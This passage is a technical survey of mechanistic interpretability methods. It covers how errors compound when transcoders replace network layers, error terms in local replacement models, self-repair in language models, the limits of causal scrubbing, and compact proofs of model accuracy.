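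This result doesn't show that errors fail to accumulate, and the conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "beyond what is reflected in the final output". Accumulating errors would also make the damage grow with every extra replaced layer. The toy chain of digits would pass the same test, even though its errors add up completely. Replacing its first step changes 10% of the answers, replacing the first two changes 20%, and replacing all three changes 30%, so each partial replacement is better than the full one. To measure accumulation, the analyst would have to compare the divergence from full replacement with the divergences from replacing single layers, or with a clean-input run.

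The adapters were also trained for partial replacement, with an additional "bridging loss" that penalises divergence when the first layers come from one model and the remaining layers from the other. Two of the three partial tests use exactly such mixtures. Without the bridging loss, the adapters still reconstructed the hidden states very well, but divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when the adapters occupied the last layers. The single-layer results are better independent evidence because the training covered few of those cases directly. The tests cover about 80 combinations, out of 268 million possible ways to choose the original or substitute version of each of the 28 layers.

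Errors can accumulate along the text as well as through the layers, because each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. The reasoning model generates thousands of tokens per answer, so this is a demanding test. The researchers cut off an answer if a short repeated phrase took up more than a quarter of any stretch of 200 tokens. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, with ten attempts at each, none of the original reasoning model's attempts were cut off, compared with 17.7% with the adapter they used for the internal tests. When they retrained the base MLPs without any sparse substitute, the figure was 3.0%, so the shorter training explains only a small part of the problem. Even so, the adapters typically recover 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training added.

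### Where in the network the errors enter

In vision transformers, researchers can see which errors reach the answer. These models cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a class token that gathers information about the whole image. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to replace MLPs in CLIP, a model that labels an image by matching it with short text descriptions. They trained the transcoders on the original activations but let the errors propagate in the test.

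The table shows the accuracy of one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The model has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11, and its original accuracy is 80.42%.

| Blocks with replaced MLPs | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 80.72% | 80.58% |
| 7–11 | 80.72% | 80.44% |
| 3–11 | 80.78% | 75.36% |
| 0–11 | 80.86% | 68.90% |

Replacing the MLPs for the class token alone does not reduce performance at any depth. Replacing them for all tokens throughout the network lowers performance by 11.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop comes from the patches, since replacing only the patch computations gives 68.74%. Ordinary transcoders, each confined to one layer, perform about as well as cross-layer ones (70.10% with everything replaced).

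Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the class token is robust because it draws on many layers, so an error in one of them matters less. A simpler explanation is that the test leaves most of the network unchanged. In ViT-B/32 there is one class token and 49 patches, so 98% of the MLP computations run as before, and attention keeps supplying the class token with nearly correct information about the image. Deleting the class token's MLP outputs would be a useful control. If accuracy hardly fell, the good scores would be little evidence that the transcoders work well.

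CLIP's structure also helps explain why late replacements are harmless. The model takes its answer from the class token after the last block, so nothing that the last block's MLP writes to a patch can affect the answer. Errors written to patches in earlier blocks have more chances to reach the class token through attention.

For the same reason, how well a layer is reconstructed poorly predicts how much replacing it harms the model. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, the transcoders reconstruct blocks 7 to 9 least accurately and block 0 almost perfectly. Yet replacing blocks 7 to 11 for all tokens leaves accuracy at 62.08%, slightly above the original 61.65%, while extending the replacement back to block 0 lowers it to 51.12%. The loss could come from errors in the early blocks or from how the later transcoders respond to altered inputs. A clean-input run with the same transcoders would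 distinguish these two causes.

The interventions on the image generator in *DifFRACT* are a less demanding test of the transcoders. When the researchers amplify or suppress a feature, they replace only the MLP that contains it with a transcoder and leave the rest of FLUX.1[schnell] unchanged. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show how well all 32 transcoders would work together, with each receiving the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers also judge the effect by the final image, which is a less sensitive measure than cross-entropy. A viewer checking whether a cat is still there will overlook a change in texture, but cross-entropy changes with every shift in probability, even when the top-ranked token stays the same.

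### Reconstruction error and output divergence

Better reconstruction does not always give better predictions, as two earlier results showed. Ordinary SAEs recover more variance than residualized ones but preserve cross-entropy less well with clean inputs, and replacing CLIP's worst-reconstructed blocks does little harm. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides a third case, in which pruned neurons give better predictions than transcoders despite reconstructing less accurately.

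This result depends on the trained linear map that follows the neurons. Without that map, the unexplained variance exceeds 100%, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output, and the predictions diverge widely from the original ones. When the researchers added further trained corrections to the map, the unexplained variance fell but the KL divergence stayed about the same.

Some of this advantage may come from the training target, because the linear map was trained to reduce the divergence as well as the reconstruction error. Still, the effect of the further corrections supports the paper's claim that part of what a transcoder reconstructs does not affect the output, at least while the rest of the model runs normally.

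That qualification matters when several substitutes run in sequence. An unusual component in the stream may not affect the original later layers, but it may affect a substitute trained only on ordinary activations. A low divergence from single-layer replacement therefore doesn't guarantee that the substitutes will combine well, particularly if the reconstruction error is high. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee it either, as the adapters without the bridging loss showed. In the vision experiments, two types of cross-layer transcoder explained practically the same share of variance (93.7%) in a second version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100. Replacing all MLPs for all tokens reduced accuracy by 3.5 percentage points with one type and 7.2 with the other.

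An analyst choosing between methods should therefore report both measures for single layers and also run the error-propagating test. The divergence in that test should count most if the purpose is to predict outputs. If the purpose is to say what a layer computes, a substitute with a large reconstruction error has left something out, even if the omission doesn't show in the output.

### Local replacement models and their error terms

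A full replacement is often too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of cases. In the other half, explaining the replacement model's answer would not explain the original's, because the two answers differ.

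The researchers therefore built a separate local replacement model for each prompt. *DifFRACT* uses the same construction for image generation, with one transcoder per MLP:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. At every MLP, compute the transcoder's output and store the difference from the MLP's real output.
3. Run the transcoders in place of the MLPs, adding the stored difference each time.
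4. Freeze the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. Do the same for the scaling factors in the normalisation layers.

The stored difference is called an error term. For MLP $i$ it is

$$q_i = m_i(x_i) - T_i(x_i),$$

so the local model writes $T_i(x_i) + q_i = m_i(x_i)$, the original output. Every layer then passes on the correct activations, and the final answer matches the original's except for rounding.

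This match is not evidence that the transcoders are accurate. If an analyst replaced every transcoder with one that always outputs zero, each error term would equal the MLP's whole output, and the local model would match just as well while explaining nothing. The local model avoids compositional error on the chosen prompt by correcting each layer's output before it reaches the next layer, which makes it an extreme form of clean-input replacement.

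This makes the remaining computation simple enough to trace. When attention, normalisation and the active features are held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the original input. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, with arrows from each source to what it influences. The contributions add up exactly to the feature's input, but this too follows from the construction. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the token it came from.

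The share of the sum that comes from features depends on the quality of the transcoders. In DifFRACT's image stream, features account for 46% of the total input to the feature under study, the original input for 12%, and error terms for 30%. The rest is lost when the researchers discard weak connections. Graphs for features in the text stream are much more complete, with 84% of the input coming from features. Error terms have no incoming arrows, although their values depend on earlier layers, so the graphs trace almost a third of the input in the image stream only as far back as uninterpreted quantities partway through the network.

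Interventions can provide evidence for a graph because its construction doesn't guarantee that it will correctly predict how the original model responds to them. An error term is correct only for the run in which the analyst recorded it. If the analyst suppresses a feature, the activations change, and so does the real difference between the MLP and transcoder outputs.

In one such test, a layer-11 feature was by far the largest source in the graph for a layer-12 feature that responds to reflections in water and mirrors. Suppressing the layer-11 feature removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, each with about 1% as much influence in the graph, changed none of the 85. This is good evidence that the first layer-11 feature matters for reflections, but weaker evidence for the graph's arrow between it and the layer-12 feature, since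 it could also affect the image by other routes.

### How to report error terms

Published graphs should show error terms as separate sources, with their share of the total for each layer. It helps to separate transcoder errors from what was lost in simplifying the graph, because a better transcoder would reduce only the transcoder errors. Keeping more of the graph would reduce the loss from simplification. DifFRACT's 30% combines transcoder errors with contributions from features that the researchers did not trace further.

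The shares should come with absolute sizes, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. If one error term contributes +5 to a feature and another contributes −5, their sum is zero, but the graph still leaves two large influences unexplained. Summing contributions across image positions, as DifFRACT does to keep its graphs readable, can hide the same kind of cancellation.

The share of each feature's input that comes from error terms also understates how much they affect a long chain. If every feature gets 70% of its input from other features and 30% from error terms, then only 0.7³, or about 34%, of the influence traced back three steps has passed only through interpreted features. Circuit Tracing measures this with the replacement score, the share of influence from input to output that travels along paths without error terms.

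A high replacement score is easy to get with enough active units. A graph that uses every neuron in the model has no error terms and scores a perfect 1.0, but it is no easier to read than the model itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore compares methods at equal numbers of active units. On 30 prompts, with between 10 and 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons and another did not. The neurons' advantage in KL divergence doesn't carry over to the replacement score, so reporting only one measure could make either method look better.

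The most direct check is to remove the error terms. The analyst runs the transcoders on the same prompts, letting errors propagate and attention change, and reports how often they still produce the original answer. Where they don't, the analyst can gradually restore the error terms from 0% to 100% of their size and record when the original answer returns. The transcoders come much closer to producing the answer on their own for a prompt that needs the error terms at only 10% of their size than for one that needs 90%, although the local replacement models for both prompts match the original model equally well.

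These figures should cover every prompt the researchers tried. The DifFRACT team built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. This is a sensible way to find interesting mechanisms, and the team says that its case studies are not an independent sample. But graphs with large error terms are probably less likely to suggest a clear hypothesis, so an average over the published graphs would overstate how complete the transcoders are.

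## Faults that output tests hide

A local replacement model gives the right answer because the analyst has stored corrections for it. But an interpretation with no stored corrections can also give the right answer while describing the wrong steps. The network may hold the same information in two places, so one copy makes up for a wrong account of the other. Two different procedures may also lead to the same result, or one faulty step may cancel another's error.

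### Two copies of the same information

Suppose a network reads a digit from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and answers "high" or "low". Branches A and B each output 1 if the digit is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The last part answers "high" if at least one branch outputs 1. In the interpretation, the last part is correct, but both branches always output 0.

| Branches taken from the interpretation | Outputs of A and B on the digit 7 | Answer on 7 | Error rate over all digits |
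|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | high | 0 |
| A only | 0, 1 | high | 0 |
| B only | 1, 0 | high | 0 |
| A and B | 0, 0 | **low** | **0.5** |

Swapping one branch never changes the answer, because the other still supplies the correct value. Comparing the branches' own states would reveal the fault, but that requires an abstraction map for each branch.

Palumbo and colleagues mention merging redundant branches into one part, but the analyst can then no longer check them separately. The analyst can also arrange the branches as a chain, in which step 2 computes B and passes A along. Replacing the first two steps then replaces both branches and changes the answer on half the digits.

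Neither option helps an output test if the interpretation is wrong about A but right about B. No combination of swaps changes the answer in that case, because the correct value always arrives through B. The axiom that Palumbo and colleagues sketch for swapping any subset of parts therefore compares every part's value, and not only the final answer. Choose any set $S$ of parts. In a mixed run, the interpretation computes the parts in $S$ and the network computes the rest, with the maps translating wherever a value passes from one to the other. For every set $S$ and every part $v$, the axiom requires

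$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,v_S(x) = v(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $v_S(x)$ is the part's value in the mixed run and $v(x)$ is its value in the ordinary run, translated into a symbol if $v$ belongs to $S$. With only A in $S$, the interpretation's 0 fails to match the network's 1 on half the digits, so the axiom catches the fault that no output test could.

Checking the axiom in full is impractical for most circuits because $n$ parts form $2^n$ sets. The 26 heads of the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small form about 67 million sets. Testing each set on 1,000 inputs, at 1,000 runs per second, would take about two years. All 144 heads of the model form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets.

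The analyst could instead test random sets of swapped parts, including each part with a probability of one half. If 3,000 random sets all pass, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of all sets fail, but faults that appear only in rare sets could remain. A fault that requires two particular parts to be swapped together affects a quarter of the sets, so a small sample easily reveals it. If the fault requires eleven particular parts, it affects one set in 2,048, and a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 61% of the time.

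Random sets also replace about half of the network at once. If the interpretation has many small errors, nearly every set will fail, and the analyst won't learn which parts are responsible. Testing all pairs is a sensible compromise, since 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. This would find the fault in the two-branch network, but it would miss a fault that a third copy also masks.

### Self-repair in language models

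Trained language models do mask faults in this way. After an analyst deletes a component, later components often change their outputs, which partly preserves the prediction. Researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) includes a toy model in which deleting a component does not reveal what it contributes. An input $u$ sets a component $x = u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component. Take $u = 5$ and delete $x$ by setting it to 0. If the later component always erases $x$, so that $f = -x$, then $y$ is 0 before and after the deletion. If it instead repairs $x$, adding nothing while $x$ is intact and $u$ once $x is deleted, then $y$ is 5 before and after. The deletion doesn't change the output in either case, even though $x$ is useless in the first and supplies the whole answer in the second.

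*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales whatever remains after a deletion. It traced another part to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head and do so less when that head is deleted. The study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

The size of the effect can be large. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, deleted the three name movers in GPT-2 small's name-completing circuit, and the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one shifted by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight backup heads made up most of the loss. Deleting the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. (These are the eleven heads that a random sample of sets would probably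 miss.)

Gong and colleagues also prove that, as long as nothing has been deleted, a fully dormant backup can look identical to a head that plays no part at all, if the analyst measures heads only one at a time. Their method therefore measures each remaining head twice:

1. Delete the head from the intact model and record the effect.
2. Delete the known heads first, then this head as well, and record the additional effect.
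3. Rank the heads by how much the effect grew.

Branch B would stand out in such a test. Swapping it alone changes no answers, but swapping it after A changes the answer on half the digits. In GPT-2 small, the ranking put a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When Gong and colleagues first deleted other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads they had removed.

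The work required grows in proportion to the number of heads instead of doubling with each added head. An analyst could swap parts instead of deleting them, but would still have to decide which parts to swap first, and a wrong choice would leave the backups undetected.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that components such as these backups are dormant at all. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. The contribution $E$ of a later unit to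 the verdict is then roughly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

A unit with $c = 0$ and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.5 in the ordinary run, pushing against the right verdict. When the analyst neutralises the core neurons, the unit's contribution rises to 0. An analyst relying on a deletion experiment would record this gain of 0.5 as repair, although nothing has switched on. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In the same test on GPT-2 small's name-completing circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

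The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also studied only one type of question and one position in the text, so their claim to have found the single explanation of self-repair is premature. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports mixed responses in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the backups' net response grew while the suppression of copied words fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response.

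If compensation is proportional to the disturbance, it also affects tests of nearly correct interpretations. Suppose later units cancel 60% of any disturbance to the answer. An error that would otherwise shift the model's preference by 1.0 then shifts it by only 0.4 when the analyst replaces the faulty part alone. If the interpretation treats those later units as constants, replacing them too removes the cancellation, and the preference shifts by the full 1.0.

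Some of this correction happens in every run, even when nothing is deleted. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the one before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A faulty substitute for a single layer may therefore look better than it is when tested alone, because the original next layer can remove some of its error.

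The substitutes can also contain redundancy. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) deleted the features of a cross-layer transcoder one at a time and found that most deletions had no effect. On average, only about 185 features for Gemma-2-2B and 255 for Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. Ranking features by single deletions therefore leaves most of them tied at zero, including some that may matter in combination.

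### Different steps with the same result

A fault can also stay hidden in a network with no spare copy if the interpretation's steps always lead to the same answer as the network's. Two widely used tests are meant to check more than the answer by altering the network's internal states.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The analyst runs the network on both, copies one part's activation from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. The analyst then makes the matching change in the interpretation and compares the network's answer with the interpretation's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

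Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses the interpretation only to determine which activations should be interchangeable if it is right. The method does not use the interpretation's own answer. Suppose that, according to the interpretation, a part checks whether the first number in the input is at least 3. If the first number is 5, the analyst may replace that part's activation with one from any other input whose first number is at least 3. Parts that are irrelevant under the interpretation get activations from random inputs. The analyst makes such replacements throughout the network and checks whether the network's average loss changes.

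Output tests often work well. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a program built to add four digits in a fixed order. The test compared 24 interpretations, one for each possible order. The correct interpretation had a loss of 0, and the loss tended to rise as more of the order was wrong. Random answers would have had a loss of 68.2.

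But they also found a pair of procedures that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish. The program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. According to the interpretation, it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. These conditions always agree for positive numbers, so the two procedures are extensionally equivalent, meaning they use different steps but give the same output for every input under consideration.

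Palumbo and colleagues match the program's value $1/x_0$ to the interpretation's value $x_0$. Causal scrubbing can then replace $1/x_0$ only with a value from another input that has the same $x_0$, so the value doesn't change. An interchange intervention does change the value, but it does not reveal the fault either. With $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = 5$, the program and the interpretation both output "no". If the source input has $x_0 = 7$, the program compares 1/7 with 1/5, the interpretation compares 7 with 5, and both output "yes". The outputs agree for every choice of digits, so the accuracy is 100%.

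Comparing the internal states can separate the two, provided the analyst restricts the abstraction map. A linear map would have to satisfy

$$\frac{p}{x_0} + q = x_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_0^2 - q\,x_0 - p = 0,$$

for fixed numbers $p$ and $q$. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so the map can be right for at most two of the nine digits. If all nine are equally likely, ε is at least 7/9, or 0.78. If the map may take reciprocals, ε falls to zero, but then the map performs the very step that the interpretation leaves out.

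For positive inputs, it is fair to describe $1/x_0$ as $x_0$ on another scale, much as a wave's frequency and period carry the same information. With $x_0 = -2$ and $x_1 = 3$, however, the program outputs "yes", because −1/2 is less than 1/3, while the interpretation gives "no". The interpretation would mislead anyone who relied on it outside the tested range.

One reply to Scheurer and colleagues points out that causal scrubbing can tell sorting algorithms apart if the interpretation spells out their intermediate steps. Spelling them out is good practice, because a single step labelled "sort the list" is compatible with any sorting algorithm. But it doesn't help with the reciprocals, because Palumbo and colleagues' version already gives $1/x_0$ its own step.

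Scheurer and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which causal scrubbing accepts an interpretation that gives different answers from the program. If the replacements lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, the average loss may stay the same. Suppose a program has a loss of 0 on half its inputs and 1 on the other half, and the replacements swap these losses. The average is still 0.5, although the loss on every input has changed. The four tests of Palumbo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the answers input by input.

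These examples count against particular tests more than against causal abstraction, the broader theory behind interchange interventions. Palumbo and colleagues describe that theory as very general and regard it as complementary to their axioms. They object that researchers in practice rely on interchange intervention accuracy, which does not directly compare internal states. But comparing states can't show whether the network uses a value, so the analyst still needs interventions.

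### Shortcuts that reproduce every state

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) provides a case in which the states match as well as the output, yet the steps are wrong. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each either +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

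The first layer has four neurons, each of which outputs zero if the value in its brackets is negative:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ equals 1 when $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

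A cross-layer transcoder was trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available per layer. With enough pressure to keep few features active, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the result directly to the second layer's output. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false. Single-layer transcoders recovered the real second step from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

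The training objective favours the shortcut because it penalises active features, and once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Some versions also penalise the size of what a feature writes, but they usually measure the writing to all layers as one long vector. The penalty for writing equally to nine layers is then only three times the penalty for writing to one, whereas nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

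Comparing states on the 16 inputs cannot expose this fault, because every state is correct, but changing an intermediate state can. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, which make $e$, $g$ and $i$ all equal 1. If the analyst sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer, the network's second layer computes ReLU(1 − 1), and $i$ becomes 0. The transcoder has already written $i = 1$ based on the original inputs, so its $i$ stays at 1 unless the change activates an unused second-layer feature.

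It is less certain whether this happens in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder traced nearly all of the influence on the answer to the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders the influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

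The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2-2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a standard software licence with "sell". The single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. The steering result supports the single-layer explanation, but Gemma's true circuit is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer explanation could be correct. The toy network is also unusually easy to implement as a lookup table because it has only 16 possible inputs.

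### Steps that correct each other

Joint training can produce wrong steps even when each substitute writes to only one layer. Suppose a network adds 3 and then adds 3 again. One substitute adds 5 and the next adds 1. Together they add 6, as the network does, so a training objective that compares only final outputs does not penalize either error.

More generally, suppose $T_1$ followed by $T_2$ is a pair of correct substitutes, and $k$ is any reversible function. If the first substitute computes $k(T_1(x))$ instead and the second undoes $k$ before applying $T_2$, the final output stays the same. In a real network, the other connections and the limited capacity of the substitutes limit which $k$ are possible, but training on the final output alone does not uniquely determine the original intermediate state.

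Component tests expose this fault easily. Given the network's own state, the second substitute adds 1 where the network adds 3. Swapping in either substitute alone also changes the final output by 2. This is the reverse of the two-branch network, where each single swap looked harmless and only the joint swap failed. The transcoders trained with propagated errors in a four-layer language model behaved much like the adding example, doing far more damage when they received clean inputs.

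Penalising errors in the intermediate states during training removes much of this freedom. But it would not have prevented the Boolean shortcut, because the transcoder in that experiment already reproduced both layers' outputs.

### Whether the intermediate states have to match

Researchers disagree about whether such faults make an explanation invalid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that they do. In their view, a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations on learned representations. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation, and consider other explanations faithful to the extent that they match it. They compare a model without an explanation to an oracle. An oracle's good record may be a reason to trust its next answer, but that reason doesn't come from the content of the answer.

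The opposing view is that an explanation has to predict only the behaviour its user cares about. A defence of causal scrubbing, posted in reply to Scheurer and colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to know why a model does well on average and whether it will keep doing well on new data. If part of the network's activity is random interference, an explanation that leaves out that interference may match individual outputs poorly and still answer the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, writing that the best level of detail depends on what the explanation is for.

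Much of the disagreement is about which interventions to allow. Someone who compares only outputs, but allows any change to an intermediate state, would reject the Boolean shortcut because setting $e$ to 0 gives different results in the network and the transcoder. Someone who allows only natural inputs would accept it. The reciprocal example is harder to judge because the two procedures agree even under interventions on the program's values, as long as those values come from positive inputs. The verdict then depends on which maps the analyst allows.

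The Boolean shortcut is also a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition, which requires only that intermediate states match. The cross-layer transcoder matches all of these states on the 16 inputs. Their informal description rules the shortcut out because it says the step-by-step explanation should match the model's internal mechanisms, but the formal definition doesn't include that requirement.

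On their account of representation, an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and replacing the activation with a misleading one misleads the model in a predictable way. In the Boolean network, $e$ meets all three conditions. The transcoder reproduces the value of $e$ but computes the answer without it, so an analyst who checked whether the information was used, as well as whether it was present, would find the missing step.

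## Error bounds that hold under composition

The tests described so far rely on samples, so they can't rule out rare failures, and their results may not hold for another distribution of inputs. Some researchers therefore try to prove statements about every input in a given set. Others look for measures of error that can be added up, so that two approximations with small errors never combine into one with a large error.

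So far, the approximations have been combined in sequence, as the steps of one network. They can also be stacked in levels. For example, an analyst might replace a network's MLPs with transcoders and then prune the result to a graph that fits on a page. The graph approximates the transcoder model, which approximates the original network, and the analyst wants to know how far the graph is from that network.

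### Turning an interpretation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied steps in sequence. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

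According to the interpretation, the head attends from the last number mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number five below the maximum gets about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

A proof in this setting consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads a model's weights and computes a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding of the model.

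A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. For example, the model must return 50 on the input 12, 50, 31, 7 if it returns 50 on every sequence that ends in 7, has 50 as its maximum and contains at most one other number, either 12 or 31. This is because a mixture of 12 and 31 can't interfere with the correct output more than the worse of the two does alone. The program therefore has to check only sequences with up to three different numbers, and its work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

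Gross and colleagues use the interpretation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They group all values of the third number that lie at least a certain distance below the maximum, and assume the worst about attention and copying separately. The program combines the most attention that any number in the group could draw with the most harmful output that any of them could cause, even if these come from different numbers. If the model would still return the maximum, the program counts every sequence in the group as correct. Otherwise, it counts them all as wrong. This works only because the head attends so little to small numbers. If it attended to all four numbers equally, most groups would probably fail.

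Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained parts of a network with whatever values would do the most damage, rather than with zeros or averages as ordinary ablations do.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Shorter proofs generally guarantee less. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
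| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the direct path as cheaply as possible | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof saves no computation at this model size, but the computation it needs would grow more slowly as models get larger.

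The researchers also measured how much of the model each proof leaves unexplained. They counted the free numbers that someone who accepted the proof's assumptions would still need to describe the model's behaviour. The proof that runs the model on every input leaves 2³⁰ of these numbers, one for each of the 64 outputs on each of the 64⁴ inputs. The second proof leaves 2¹⁴ and the third leaves 2¹³.

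Because the program "return the largest number" is always right, it disagrees with the model only when the model is wrong. The second proof therefore shows that the interpretation's final ε is at most 4.7% over all possible inputs, with no sampling uncertainty. But a random sample of 80,000 inputs would probably give an upper limit of about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Sampling is therefore better for an analyst who only wants the average accuracy.

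The proofs are more useful as a test of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method, because a good explanation should make a proof shorter and its bound tighter. The analyst has to consider length and tightness together, since running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

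There is some evidence that better interpretations lead to tighter bounds at a fixed proof length. Several of the proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number, and the bounds were tighter in models where this is closer to the truth. But even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, a typical difference between models changed the bound by only about three percentage points.

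### Why small errors lead to large bounds

The lowest bounds are low partly because Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about how small errors combine. The model computes attention scores by multiplying four matrices. The researchers split each matrix into a large part they understand and a remainder that looks like noise. Multiplying the four remainders gives an error term, and the proof has to limit how much this term can raise one number's attention score relative to another's.

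In the model they studied most closely, the error term never changes the difference between two scores by more than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 increases its score by about 7, so the actual error is harmless. The next table shows the limits that different calculations can prove.

| Calculation | Limit on the error | Equivalent difference between input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and find the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
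| Multiply the matrices and compute how far the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Compute how far each matrix can stretch a vector and multiply the four factors | 43 | 6 |
| Do the same with a cheaper measure of each matrix's size, the Frobenius norm | 2,732 | 390 |

The last limit is useless, because the inputs only go up to 63.

Multiplying the stretching factors gives the right answer only if each matrix maps the vector it stretches most onto the vector that the next matrix stretches most. The recursion with the factor $L$ makes the same assumption. Matrices that look like noise rarely line up this way, but a proof can't assume they don't. The only way the researchers found to prove it fully was to multiply the matrices, which the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. The researchers call such errors compounding structureless errors.

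A more careful method, based on differences within the rows of each matrix, narrows the gap. It gives a limit of 5.67 if the program multiplies some of the matrices first, and 97 if it multiplies none of them. For this model, skipping that multiplication lowers the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

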